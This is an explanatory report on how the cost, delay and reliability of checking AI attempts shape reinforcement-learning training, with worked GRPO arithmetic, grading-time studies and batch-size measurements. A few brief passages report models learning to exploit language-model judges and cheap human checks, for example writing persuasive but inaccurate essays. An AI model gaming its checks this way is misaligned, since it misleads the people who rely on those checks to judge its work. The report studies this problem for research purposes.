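# Feedback cost and iteration speed in training AI on complex skilled tasks

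## How a model learns from checked attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task, a checker judges the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like those that scored well more likely. The checker may be a person, a program, another model or a real-world result. Feedback cost is the money, waiting time, expert labour and computing used to judge attempts. It is almost zero for a school arithmetic problem. For a structural design, a legal brief or a month of laboratory work, properly judging one attempt can use more of these resources than the attempt itself, and training may require thousands or even millions of judgments.

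### Predicting text and learning by trial

A language model is first trained to predict existing text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the one that actually followed. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that this objective stayed the same while models grew from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions. Because the text already contains the correct next token, nobody has to grade the predictions, and a page of a thousand tokens provides a thousand training examples.

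A model trained to continue documents learns what is likely to come next, which may not be correct. It also practises only on openings from other people's finished work, never on its own partly correct drafts, which it will have to continue when it solves a problem alone.

In RL, the model writes something new, and there is no existing answer to compare it with. Until they are checked, a working patch and a broken one are both just text to which the model assigned a high probability, so the model can't learn from either attempt. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that prediction updates the model token by token, while RL tunes whole responses and can show the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. In the simplest case, an attempt is one prompt and one reply. For a software agent, *FC-SWE* (2026) defines an attempt as one full run, from the repository's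 original state to the verdict on the submitted patch.

Developers normally use both kinds of training, starting with prediction. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, divides the later stages by what does the judging. In this account, a model learns form by imitating good examples, taste from a learned judge, and judgment from a program such as a unit test.

### One update, step by step

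In bug repair, for example, a model is given a description of a bug in an open-source project and the repository from before the fix. A set of tests checks the model's patch, returning 1 if the patched program passes and 0 if it does not. A widely used method for learning from such checks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics, and *SWE-growth* (2026) applies it to bug repair.

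The training software selects the task and has the model attempt it, say, eight times, each time from a clean copy of the repository. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. They can also be long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 15 to 50 actions per attempt as typical for an issue of this kind, with groups of 8 to 16 attempts. The tests then run on each attempt. Suppose two pass and six fail.

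The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their average is 0.25. GRPO turns each reward *r* into a number known as the advantage:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The eight numbers add up to zero.

The last step is to update the weights. For every token of every attempt, the software calculates which small change to the weights would have made that token more probable, multiplies that change by the attempt's advantage, and updates the weights using the sum of the results. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the bug. Training can distinguish the two only over many attempts. Two restraints keep each update small. The first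 limits how far an update can move a token's probability and still gain from doing so (*SWE-growth* sets the limit at 20 per cent). The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

The formula compares each reward with the group average because a pass is more informative on a task the model usually fails. A pass gets +0.38 when the model fixes a bug in seven of eight attempts, but +2.65 when it fixes the bug in only one. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* replaced that network with the group average. Some variants use a slightly different baseline. *FC-SWE*, for example, compares each attempt with the average of the *others* in its group. With any of these group baselines, if all eight attempts fail, every attempt is exactly average and the eight checks provide no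 training signal.

*DeepSeekMath* also relates this method to ordinary prediction. Both train the model by adjusting its parameters to change the probability of given tokens. In imitation, every token's update is multiplied by 1, while in RL the multiplier comes from the reward and may be negative, which makes the token less probable. In a loop like this one, a check affects learning only through that multiplier.

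Learning this way takes a great many checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which Lambert calls the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, gives the settings of a full run. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, 512 in all, and the run for the R1-Zero model lasted 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million checked attempts. If a mathematician had spent an hour checking each attempt, the work would have taken roughly 2,700 working years. Programs did it instead, comparing final answers with an answer key, running code against test cases and verifying the format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

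Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, each limited to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero used 16, with a limit of 32,768 tokens that later doubled. *SWE-World* (2026), which trained software agents, used 4. A fixed budget would lead to smaller groups for longer attempts, but these projects differ in too many other ways for three numbers to prove that this is the reason.

### Five features of a check

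It is tempting to talk about "the cost of feedback" as one quantity. For training it helps to keep five things apart.

Setup cost is what the developer spends once, before the model makes any attempts. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a setup pipeline for bug fixes that takes a change the project's maintainers have already accepted and splits it into the fix and the tests. The pipeline then rebuilds the repository as it was before the fix and checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. An automated agent repairs checkers that do not produce these results.

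The price per check is the cost of judging one more attempt. If setup costs *S* and each check costs *p*, the average cost of judging *n* attempts is *S*/*n* + *p* per attempt. A test suite has a high *S* and a tiny *p*, so its average cost falls as it checks more attempts. An expert reader has almost no setup cost, but *p* hardly falls as they judge more attempts.

Delay is the time between the end of an attempt and the arrival of its reward. Inexpensive feedback can still be slow. A customer's decision to renew a contract, for example, costs nothing to record but may take a year to arrive. Programs that check attempts can be slow too. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the graphics processor sat nearly idle while a proof checker on ordinary processors went through each step.

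Checks also differ in the information they return. The tests in the example return one of two results, while a reviewer might give a score, a ranking or a page of comments.

The fifth is error. A false positive is a wrong attempt that passes, so training reinforces the mistake, and a false negative is a correct attempt that fails. Both occur in bug-fix data. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the stated task, and tests that required the output to repeat a typo from the original code.

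Improving one feature of feedback often worsens another. According to the Qwen Team, unit tests scale well but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Judgments by language models also scale and cover more, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Expert review is faithful to what the user wanted and hard to exploit, but developers cannot get enough of it.

### An early attempt to save human feedback

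The human time needed to check attempts was already a problem years before anyone trained a chatbot this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games. An agent of that kind needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the researchers judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person score all of it.

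The researchers showed people pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, an early version of what is now called a reward model, learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. One of them learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

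The five features are easy to identify in this experiment. The setup was a task description of one or two sentences. Each comparison took three to five seconds and gave a single preference. The method allowed for error by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, or less than a cent each. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

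Those numbers are for short clips that anyone can judge. Christiano and colleagues noticed that, past a certain length, the time people needed to judge a clip grew roughly linearly with its length. A one-hour expert review takes about 900 times as long as a four-second comparison, and any difference in wages adds to the cost. One expert would need two and a half working years to complete 5,000 such reviews.

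### Wei's verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this sort of observation into a rule. The easier a task is to verify, he says, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task trainable:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
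- fast: a check takes seconds
- scalable: many checks can run at the same time
- low noise: the verdict follows the real quality closely
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong

Wei's list includes four of the five features above in some form. It leaves out setup cost, which Wei discusses separately as up-front work a developer can do to make a task easier to check. For example, a competition problem is trivial to mark once there is an answer key, and code can be checked without anyone reading it if there are enough test cases.

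He sorts tasks by how much work they take to check compared with how much they take to do. Some are much easier to check, such as a Sudoku, or a question that takes hundreds of web pages to answer and one search to confirm. Some take about the same work, like adding two 900-digit numbers. Others are harder to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it takes years to find out whether a diet benefits people, though anyone can invent one in a sentence.

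Wei explains all this by how much a model learns per unit of time. Fast, clean checks allow many updates with a lot of signal in each, and he says progress has so far been faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. Making 10,400 updates takes about a week at one a minute, but about 28 years at one a day if each update has to wait for the last.

Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if each attempt can start afresh, many attempts are practical, and an automated process can reward them.

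Wei's law is a heuristic. He says that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but he gives no unit for either, so the word is figurative. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and that those benchmarks were easy to verify. But he also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. That leaves very few of them for comparison, so we can't tell from the record how AI would have done on hard-to-verify benchmarks.

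Two papers from 2025 support one part of the argument, that tasks differ in how easy they are to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* had language models check answers and found that Sudoku and some sets of mathematics problems were easier to verify, relative to solving them, than matrix multiplication, where no shortcut exists. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* counted the tool calls that models needed to find an answer on the web and to confirm one, and the gap between the two counts widened as questions got harder. Neither result shows how well a model trains on such tasks.

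In a blog post, Alperen Keles gives prime factorization as a counterexample to Wei's law. Multiplying the proposed factors checks an answer instantly and perfectly, but it doesn't show how close a wrong answer was, so a model gets no signal about which wrong answers are better. Wei's wording partly avoids this objection, since he limits the law to tasks that are possible to solve and lists continuous reward among his properties. He also suggests that averaging right-or-wrong verdicts over many examples can make the reward continuous, but this works only if some attempts succeed, since otherwise the average is always zero.

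The Qwen Team raises a deeper objection. It argues that the old asymmetry is reversing for today's coding agents, so that producing a complicated candidate solution is now easy and verifying it reliably is harder. One of Wei's own examples of easy checking is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can see that the pages load, but it takes much longer to find out whether the site keeps private photographs private or can handle a million visitors.

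## What it costs to check different kinds of work

Wei gives no unit for how easy a task is to check, but it can be measured in minutes and dollars. Researchers who hire people to judge AI output often record how long each judgment takes. The times range from a few seconds for a choice between two pictures to tens of hours for one replicated research paper. There are only rough estimates for longer checks, where someone has to run an experiment or wait for events.

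### Pictures and short texts

Images are the fastest kind of work for people to check. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) showed phone users two generated images and asked which they preferred, or which had fewer impossible-looking things in it. Sessions of up to three choices averaged 12.5 seconds, or about four seconds a choice in a full session. The researchers gathered over two million votes in a few days, from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Both work for Rapidata, which sells this service, so they have a reason to make it look easy. But Christiano and colleagues also recorded roughly four seconds for clips of simulated robots.

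Raters take longer when there is more to look at or when researchers insist on care. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 expert annotators compared paintings using a tool that made them look for at least ten seconds, and their median times were 21 to 28 seconds a pair. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), raters chose between two whole sets of images for a project presentation. A choice took 106 seconds and cost about $0.50, or $17 an hour.

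Text takes longer to check because someone has to read it. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute on average to judge how helpful or harmless a reply in a conversation was, and about six minutes if they also explained their reasons aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult queries, a hundred times as long as a phone user takes to choose between two pictures. Marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds, probably because they had already done most of the work by reading carefully.

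Four-second judgments are cheap to collect but noisy. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people typed a description, received two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The app collected 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, who were unpaid and took part because they wanted the images. The researchers then asked friends and colleagues to guess which image a user had chosen, giving half a point when only one side said "tie". The guessers, who did not know what the user had hoped to see, scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for random guessing. A model trained on the rankings scored 70.5 per cent.

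Researchers therefore pay for many judgments of the same images. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected 26 votes on every pair, and for *HPSv3* (2025), a newer preference dataset, 9 to 19 people scored each image. Twenty-six votes at four seconds each take nearly two minutes and cost about 50 cents at $17 an hour, which is still very little compared with the price of an expert.

### Professional work

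OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures for expert checking. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something a professional had produced at work, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. Detailed grading covered 220 of these tasks. For each comparison, an expert from the occupation read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and wrote a justification. This took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three experts graded each attempt, so scoring one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time expert work.

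Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which OpenAI priced at $86 using the median wage for each occupation. Doing the task would have taken a professional 404 minutes and cost $361. By that comparison, these tasks are fairly easy to check, since checking takes about a quarter as long as doing them.

In training, however, models make the attempts. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professionals, so an attempt took about 4.5 minutes and cost 76 cents. The expert's check took 24 times as long and cost over 100 times as much. Wei's comparison of checking a task with doing it therefore depends on who does the task. As models get faster and cheaper, the same expert review becomes a larger share of the total time and cost.

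Even an hour of an expert's attention doesn't guarantee a verdict that other experts share. Two experts grading the same sample agreed 71 per cent of the time. Kirstain and colleagues used the same scoring rule for ties in their study of pictures, where onlookers reached 68 per cent. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies may have had different numbers of ties and the onlookers were guessing somebody else's taste. When OpenAI asked other experts to review deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, 23 per cent of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

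OpenAI also built an automated grader using GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time. It was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. The grader had no internet access and could run only Python, among other limits, so Patwardhan and colleagues set aside 12 of the 220 tasks that it could not handle. They still recommend using human experts for grading.

The $86 is probably too low, because OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages likely understate what such people cost, but say only that the experts were "well compensated". *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) paid its image annotators $30 an hour, and another OpenAI project assumed $100 an hour for machine-learning experts. Harder tasks also need more specialised graders, as the AI policy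 researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, so a developer can't simply hire a large low-wage workforce to mark them.

### Replicating a research paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the AI research benchmark that assumed $100 an hour, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers with code written from scratch. A human expert would need at least several days to reproduce one paper.

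For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors wrote a rubric, a tree of weighted criteria. They kept splitting the criteria until an expert who knew the paper could judge each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of over 400 per paper. An agent's score is the weighted share of these criteria it passes. Each rubric took several weeks to write.

Checking an attempt has two stages. A fresh machine runs the agent's code, which took 5.5 minutes on average, and then a grader goes through the rubric. Grading took human experts tens of hours per paper. Running the code shows whether it runs and what numbers it produces, but someone still has to decide whether the right experiment produced them.

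A 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400. Starace and colleagues estimated that a human check would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work, which is less than the "tens of hours" they give themselves. A model judge cost $66 and scored 0.83 against human grades, where 1 means no wrong passes and no wrong failures. A lighter check that reads the code without running it cost $10, but o1's scores on it correlated only weakly with its scores on the full check (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

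Some questions can't be settled by reading. Toner's example is whether a proposed chemical reaction will produce a given substance, which someone has to test in a laboratory. Wei's diet example is another.

| What is judged | Time to produce it | Checker | Time per check | Price per check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generated images | seconds | any phone user | about 4 seconds | not given | Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen |
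| A chatbot's reply | seconds | paid or volunteer evaluator | 56–57 seconds | not given | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Two sets of images | seconds | paid rater | 106 seconds | $0.50 | *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* |
| Whether research code runs | up to 12 hours (agent) | program | 5.5 minutes | not given | Starace and colleagues |
| Two long answers to a hard query | seconds to minutes | annotator | 7 minutes | not given | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
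| A professional deliverable | 4.5 minutes (GPT-5), 404 minutes (professional) | expert in the occupation | 109 minutes | $86 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| A replicated research paper | up to 12 hours (agent), days (expert) | machine-learning expert | 12 hours to tens of hours | $1,200 or more | Starace and colleagues |
| A proposed chemical synthesis | minutes | laboratory | length of the experiment | not given | Toner |
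| A new diet | one sentence | a population that follows it | years | not given | Wei |

The production times for images, chatbot replies and the proposed synthesis are typical values, not measurements from the studies. Running a test suite may take a second for a small function, or hours for code that has to train a model before its result can be tested. The longest human check that researchers timed took at least ten thousand times as long as the shortest.

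Users of AI also spend time checking, but only on output they plan to use, whereas developers need a verdict on every attempt. Users can also skip the check and accept the risk. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time when an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the task personally if it falls short. GPT-5's version beat the professional's 39 per cent of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for doing the task personally. That comes to about 360 minutes, against 404 without AI. An instant answer from GPT-5 would save less than five minutes more. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes "Some Simple Economics of AGI", an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which production is cheap and human checking is scarce. They argue that firms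 have mostly adopted AI where people can check its work quickly, and that automating junior jobs removes the experience from which future checkers would learn.

### Why pictures are cheap to judge, and novels aren't

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing two image captions took almost as long as scoring one, because raters had twice as much to read. Comparison saved much more time in a related study of art, where raters could take in a whole picture at once instead of reading through a text. They took 27 seconds to score a work directly and only 10 seconds to say which of two was better.

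Judging a picture also takes no training, at least if the aim is to please ordinary people. The annotators for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) had no special training in art. *GameLabel-10K* (2024) recruited people playing a mobile game, reasoning that most players could do the job. To catch players who clicked at random, the researchers included pairs where one image belonged to a completely different description, and they switched players who did badly back to watching advertisements.

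Pictures are also easier to check because small flaws rarely matter. If a hand has six fingers, the user can generate another picture. When the aim is to make pictures people like, the viewer's reaction is what the developer wants to measure, so a hidden flaw can't make the check wrong.

These advantages apply to short work whose quality is visible on the surface, and much creative work is neither short nor easy to judge that way. A 90,000-word novel takes about six hours to read at 250 words a minute. The reader can't save much time by sampling pages, because whether the ending works depends on what happened in chapter two. A single paragraph takes under a minute to read, but a model trained on judgments of single paragraphs would learn to write good paragraphs, not necessarily good novels.

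A quick check of a fact-heavy essay measures something different from a thorough one. A reader can tell in five minutes whether the essay reads well. But if it contains forty factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking its accuracy takes more than three hours. A model trained on the five-minute judgment learns to write persuasive essays, whether or not they are accurate. The same can happen with images. A floor plan may look fine to someone viewing it on a phone and still have a staircase that leads into a wall, or a load that nothing supports.

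Karpathy lists creative and strategic work among the tasks on which AI lags, but he is referring to automated rewards, which don't include a viewer's taste.

### Expensive, vague, contested or impossible to check

Tasks can be hard to check for different reasons, which are worth separating because they call for different remedies. People often put all such tasks under one label, such as "hard to verify" or "fuzzy". *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met.

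Some work is expensive to check but not otherwise difficult. Experts know how to grade a replication of a paper, and a developer with enough money could pay every available expert to do it. Other work is hard to check now but easier later. An executive can only guess today whether a business strategy is sound. In a year, there will be sales figures to judge it by, though they will also reflect luck and what competitors did.

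A vague task needs a better description. If a client asks for a "more modern" website, paying a second reviewer won't reveal what the client meant. Patwardhan and colleagues mostly avoided this vagueness in their tasks, and experts rated 89 per cent of the prompts as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to format the result.

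Judges of contested work may each have a clear standard, but the standards differ, as when one lawyer wants an aggressive brief and another wants a conciliatory one. More hours of review won't reconcile them, so the developer has to choose whose judgment to follow or average over many people. Some of the disagreement among OpenAI's experts may be of this kind and some may be mistakes, but the 71 per cent figure doesn't separate the two.

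A few questions have no workable check. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A company also can't find out for certain how a merger it rejected would have gone.

How hard a task is to check is a separate question from whether it has one right answer. Toner's chemical reaction either works or doesn't, but finding out is expensive. A reader can quickly check a poem against a list of constraints, even though many different poems would satisfy it.

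A task can also look impossible to check because the attempts are so poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over three years, on one research-reproduction task. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

*Benchmarking Real Work* describes a bias that also affects the table above. Researchers tend to leave fuzzy tasks out of benchmarks because they can't grade them, and the author thinks long software projects contain more of this work than short ones. The measured prices therefore come from tasks that somebody managed to grade, and long professional work may typically cost more to check. The post proposes saving a copy of a software project before an engineer starts a real task, then having a model write the specification and grading conditions once the engineer has finished. The engineer already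 knows the problem, so they should need much less time than a stranger to check an AI's attempt, though the proposal has no results so far.

### Did image generators come early because pictures are cheap to check?

The Educating Silicon blog post *On the ordering of miracles* (2023) argues instead that AI learned to make pictures early because the internet held vast numbers of them and because mistakes did little harm. An AI artist is useful even if it fails half the time, unlike an AI driver that crashes on half its trips.

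In the post's rough comparison, a tenth of a mile of driving counts as one output. Human drivers have a collision every 20,000 to 500,000 miles, so an equally safe AI could fail only once in 200,000 to 5 million outputs. Better accuracy also requires more training data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, halving the avoidable prediction error takes about ten times as much.

The first good image generators learned mainly from existing pictures and captions, which nobody had to grade one attempt at a time. When Kirstain and colleagues collected people's rankings of generated images, the generators in their app already worked, and there was still no large open dataset of such preferences. This timing favours existing data as the explanation for the first good generators. Checked attempts can help explain only the later improvements.

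Easy checking may have helped the researchers who built image generators, because they could discover flaws in an automatic measure by showing people some pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common automatic measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and ignores the description the user typed. Kirstain and colleagues tested it on nine models and found a correlation of −0.90 with human preferences, so it tended to favour the models that people liked less.

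The two explanations also overlap. Errors in pictures are tolerable partly because the user can spot a bad picture and throw it away. Educating Silicon says that a protein-design model with a 90 per cent failure rate is still useful, since a laboratory can test ten candidates and keep the one that works. The same failure rate would be much harder to tolerate if each test took ten years. With driving, anyone can see a crash, but confirming that crashes are rare enough takes a great deal of driving. To be 95 per cent confident that a car has fewer than one collision per 500,000 miles, testers would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without a collision.

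Telling the explanations apart requires tasks that have plenty of data but are hard to check, or tasks that have little data but are easy to check. Go is a good example of the second kind. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned without any human games by playing against itself, with the rules determining the winner. Easy checks made up for the missing data. Founder Collective, an investment firm, suggests translation into Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, as a task that is easy for a native speaker but on which AI is stuck for lack of data. This example separates the explanations less clearly, because a language with few speakers also has few people who can check translations.

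GDPval tests work such as reports and spreadsheets, which have many existing examples, but each expert comparison takes over an hour. In 2025, experts rated 47.6 per cent of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's. Slow checking therefore does not prevent models from doing such work well, though the result doesn't show whether they learned it from existing documents, expert grading or practice on tasks that are quicker to check.

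To test the effect of checking costs directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same coding problems, with the same test suite and budget, but deduct $86 from one copy's budget each time the suite grades a solution. The data and the tolerance for errors would be identical, so any gap between the copies would come from the price of checking.

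## How the price and delay of checks set the pace of training

Checks at $86 each would quickly use up a training budget, because a run needs hundreds of thousands of them. Slow checks delay the next update even when they are free, so a developer has to plan for time and money separately.

### Two budgets

In the simplest kind of run, the software generates a batch of attempts, waits for all the checks, updates the model and starts again. The run takes

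time = *N* × (*g* + *v* + *u*)

where *N* is the number of updates, *g* is the time needed to generate a batch, *v* is the wait until the last check on that batch comes back, and *u* is the time needed to change the weights. The same run costs

money = *S* + *N* × *B* × (*c* + *p*)

where *S* is the setup cost, *B* is the number of attempts per update, *c* is the price of the computing for one attempt, and *p* is the price of one check.

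A training run of 1,000 updates with 512 attempts each needs 512,000 checks, one per attempt. At five seconds each, the checks would take one person 711 hours, or about four months of working time. At $17 an hour, the wage in one of the image studies, they would cost about $12,000. This is a modest run, since *DeepSeek-R1* used batches of the same size for ten times as many updates, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) mentions an earlier project, ProRL, that made about 2,000 updates.

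If each check takes an hour, the same run needs 512,000 hours of labour, which is 256 working years, or $51.2 million at $100 an hour. The attempts would cost about $390,000 at 76 cents each, GPT-5's cost for a professional task. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, so halving the cost of running the model would barely reduce it.

At that price, an automatic checker can be worth a large setup cost. Suppose the run uses 2,000 different tasks, so the model attempts each one 256 times. Human checks then cost $25,600 per task. A program that checks attempts equally well saves money if it costs less than that to build and run.

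Even if the price of each check stays fixed, a longer delay slows training. At ten minutes per update, 1,000 updates take about seven days. At one day per update they take 2.7 years, and at three months per update they take 250 years.

### What more checkers can do

If an update needs 512 hour-long reviews, one person takes 512 hours to write them, 64 people take eight hours, and 512 people take one. The total wage bill is the same each time, so a developer who can find the people gets the extra speed at no extra cost. Even 5,120 people would take an hour, though, because someone still has to read each attempt from start to finish. At that rate, 1,000 updates take about six months of eight-hour working days. Adding reviewers also doesn't shorten the wait when the feedback is a later event, such as a customer's decision whether to renew a contract.

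Updates have to happen in sequence because each one changes what the model does next. A model that has just learned to run the tests before submitting a patch will make different mistakes than before, and only new attempts will reveal them. Once *v* is as short as it can get, the remaining way to save time is to make fewer updates and learn more from each by using larger batches.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how far this can go. Each training example suggests a direction in which to change the weights, and each suggestion is partly noise. Averaging over a batch of *B* examples divides the variance of the noise by *B*. In a small batch the average is still mostly noise, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. In a very large batch the average already points the right way, and doubling it wastes the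 extra examples. Their formula is

progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / *B*)

where the noise scale measures how large the noise in a single example is compared with the signal. For a whole run this gives a trade-off between the number of updates *N* and the total number of examples *E*:

(*N*/*N*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1

Here *N*min is the smallest number of updates that could reach the target with unlimited examples, and *E*min is the smallest number of examples that could reach it with unlimited updates. The ratio *E*min/*N*min is the critical batch size. A run with this batch size needs twice the minimum number of both updates and examples. A run with ten times that batch size needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum number of examples. Checking more examples in parallel cannot reduce the number of updates below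 *N*min.

In experiments by McCandlish and colleagues, the largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of game steps for agents playing Dota 2. They expected complex RL tasks to have more noise, because the environment is partly random and it is hard to tell which action earned the reward. More noise keeps parallel checking useful for longer, but only because each checked attempt is less informative. The run therefore needs more checked attempts, which is a drawback when checks are expensive.

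The critical batch size also changes as a model learns. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learns to predict text, its critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, they used 43 per cent fewer updates than the original run and got a slightly better result.

### Measurements on language models

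Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in RL in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem and the same hardware throughout, and counted the updates it needed to reach 77 per cent on two years of AIME problems. Programs checked the answers. The last two columns of the table show how long the same runs would take if results took a day to arrive, and how much they would cost if each check cost $100.

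| Attempts per update | Updates needed | Attempts used | Measured time | Waiting, at one day per update | Checks, at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 hours | 200 days | $10.2 million |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 hours | 120 days | $12.3 million |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 hours | 60 days | $12.3 million |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 hours | 30 days | $12.3 million |
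| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 hours | 15 days | $12.3 million |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 hours | 12 days | $19.7 million |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 hours | 6 days | $19.7 million |

With fast automatic checks, the best batch size saves only about five hours compared with the smallest. With a one-day delay, raising the batch size from 512 to 8,192 attempts per update cuts the wait from over six months to about two weeks and requires only a fifth more checks. Raising it further to 32,768 saves another nine days but costs an extra $7.4 million.

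A one-day delay in feedback doesn't have to stretch training to years if the developer can check thousands of attempts at once. If each check is an hour-long expert review, finishing 8,192 of them in an eight-hour day takes 1,024 experts. A developer may be able to find that many for general office work, but probably not for a narrow speciality.

These counts are probably low for harder work. Li and colleagues started with a capable model and chose 4,853 problems that it could sometimes solve. They also counted only the attempts they used for updates, which excludes groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, even though those attempts need checking too. They measured progress at intervals, so the number of updates needed to reach the target is approximate.

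Larger batches also need a larger learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. Li and colleagues raised it with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67 per cent more attempts and took longer to train. Developers find such settings by trial and error, which is affordable when a program checks the attempts. The eight runs in this comparison used about 1.2 million checked attempts, which would have cost $119 million at $100 a check.

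In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts between more problems per update, more attempts per problem, and more updates. Their experiments used about 120,000 GPU hours. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems it reached 512, which at 32 problems per update makes 16,384 attempts per update. If each attempt needed an hour-long check costing $100, the checks for one such update would cost about $1.6 million.

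On harder problems, fewer attempts per problem and more updates worked better, because many attempts at a problem are wasted if the model never solves it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that parallel attempts can't simply replace successive updates. With few attempts per problem, the model improves quickly and then stalls. With many, it keeps improving but still needs enough updates to do so. One reason is that an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another, and more attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

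A developer who can only afford small batches may also end up with a worse model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, runs with larger batches improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final score. Those with smaller batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on problems similar to the training set were still rising. The largest mathematics run used 2,048 problems per update.

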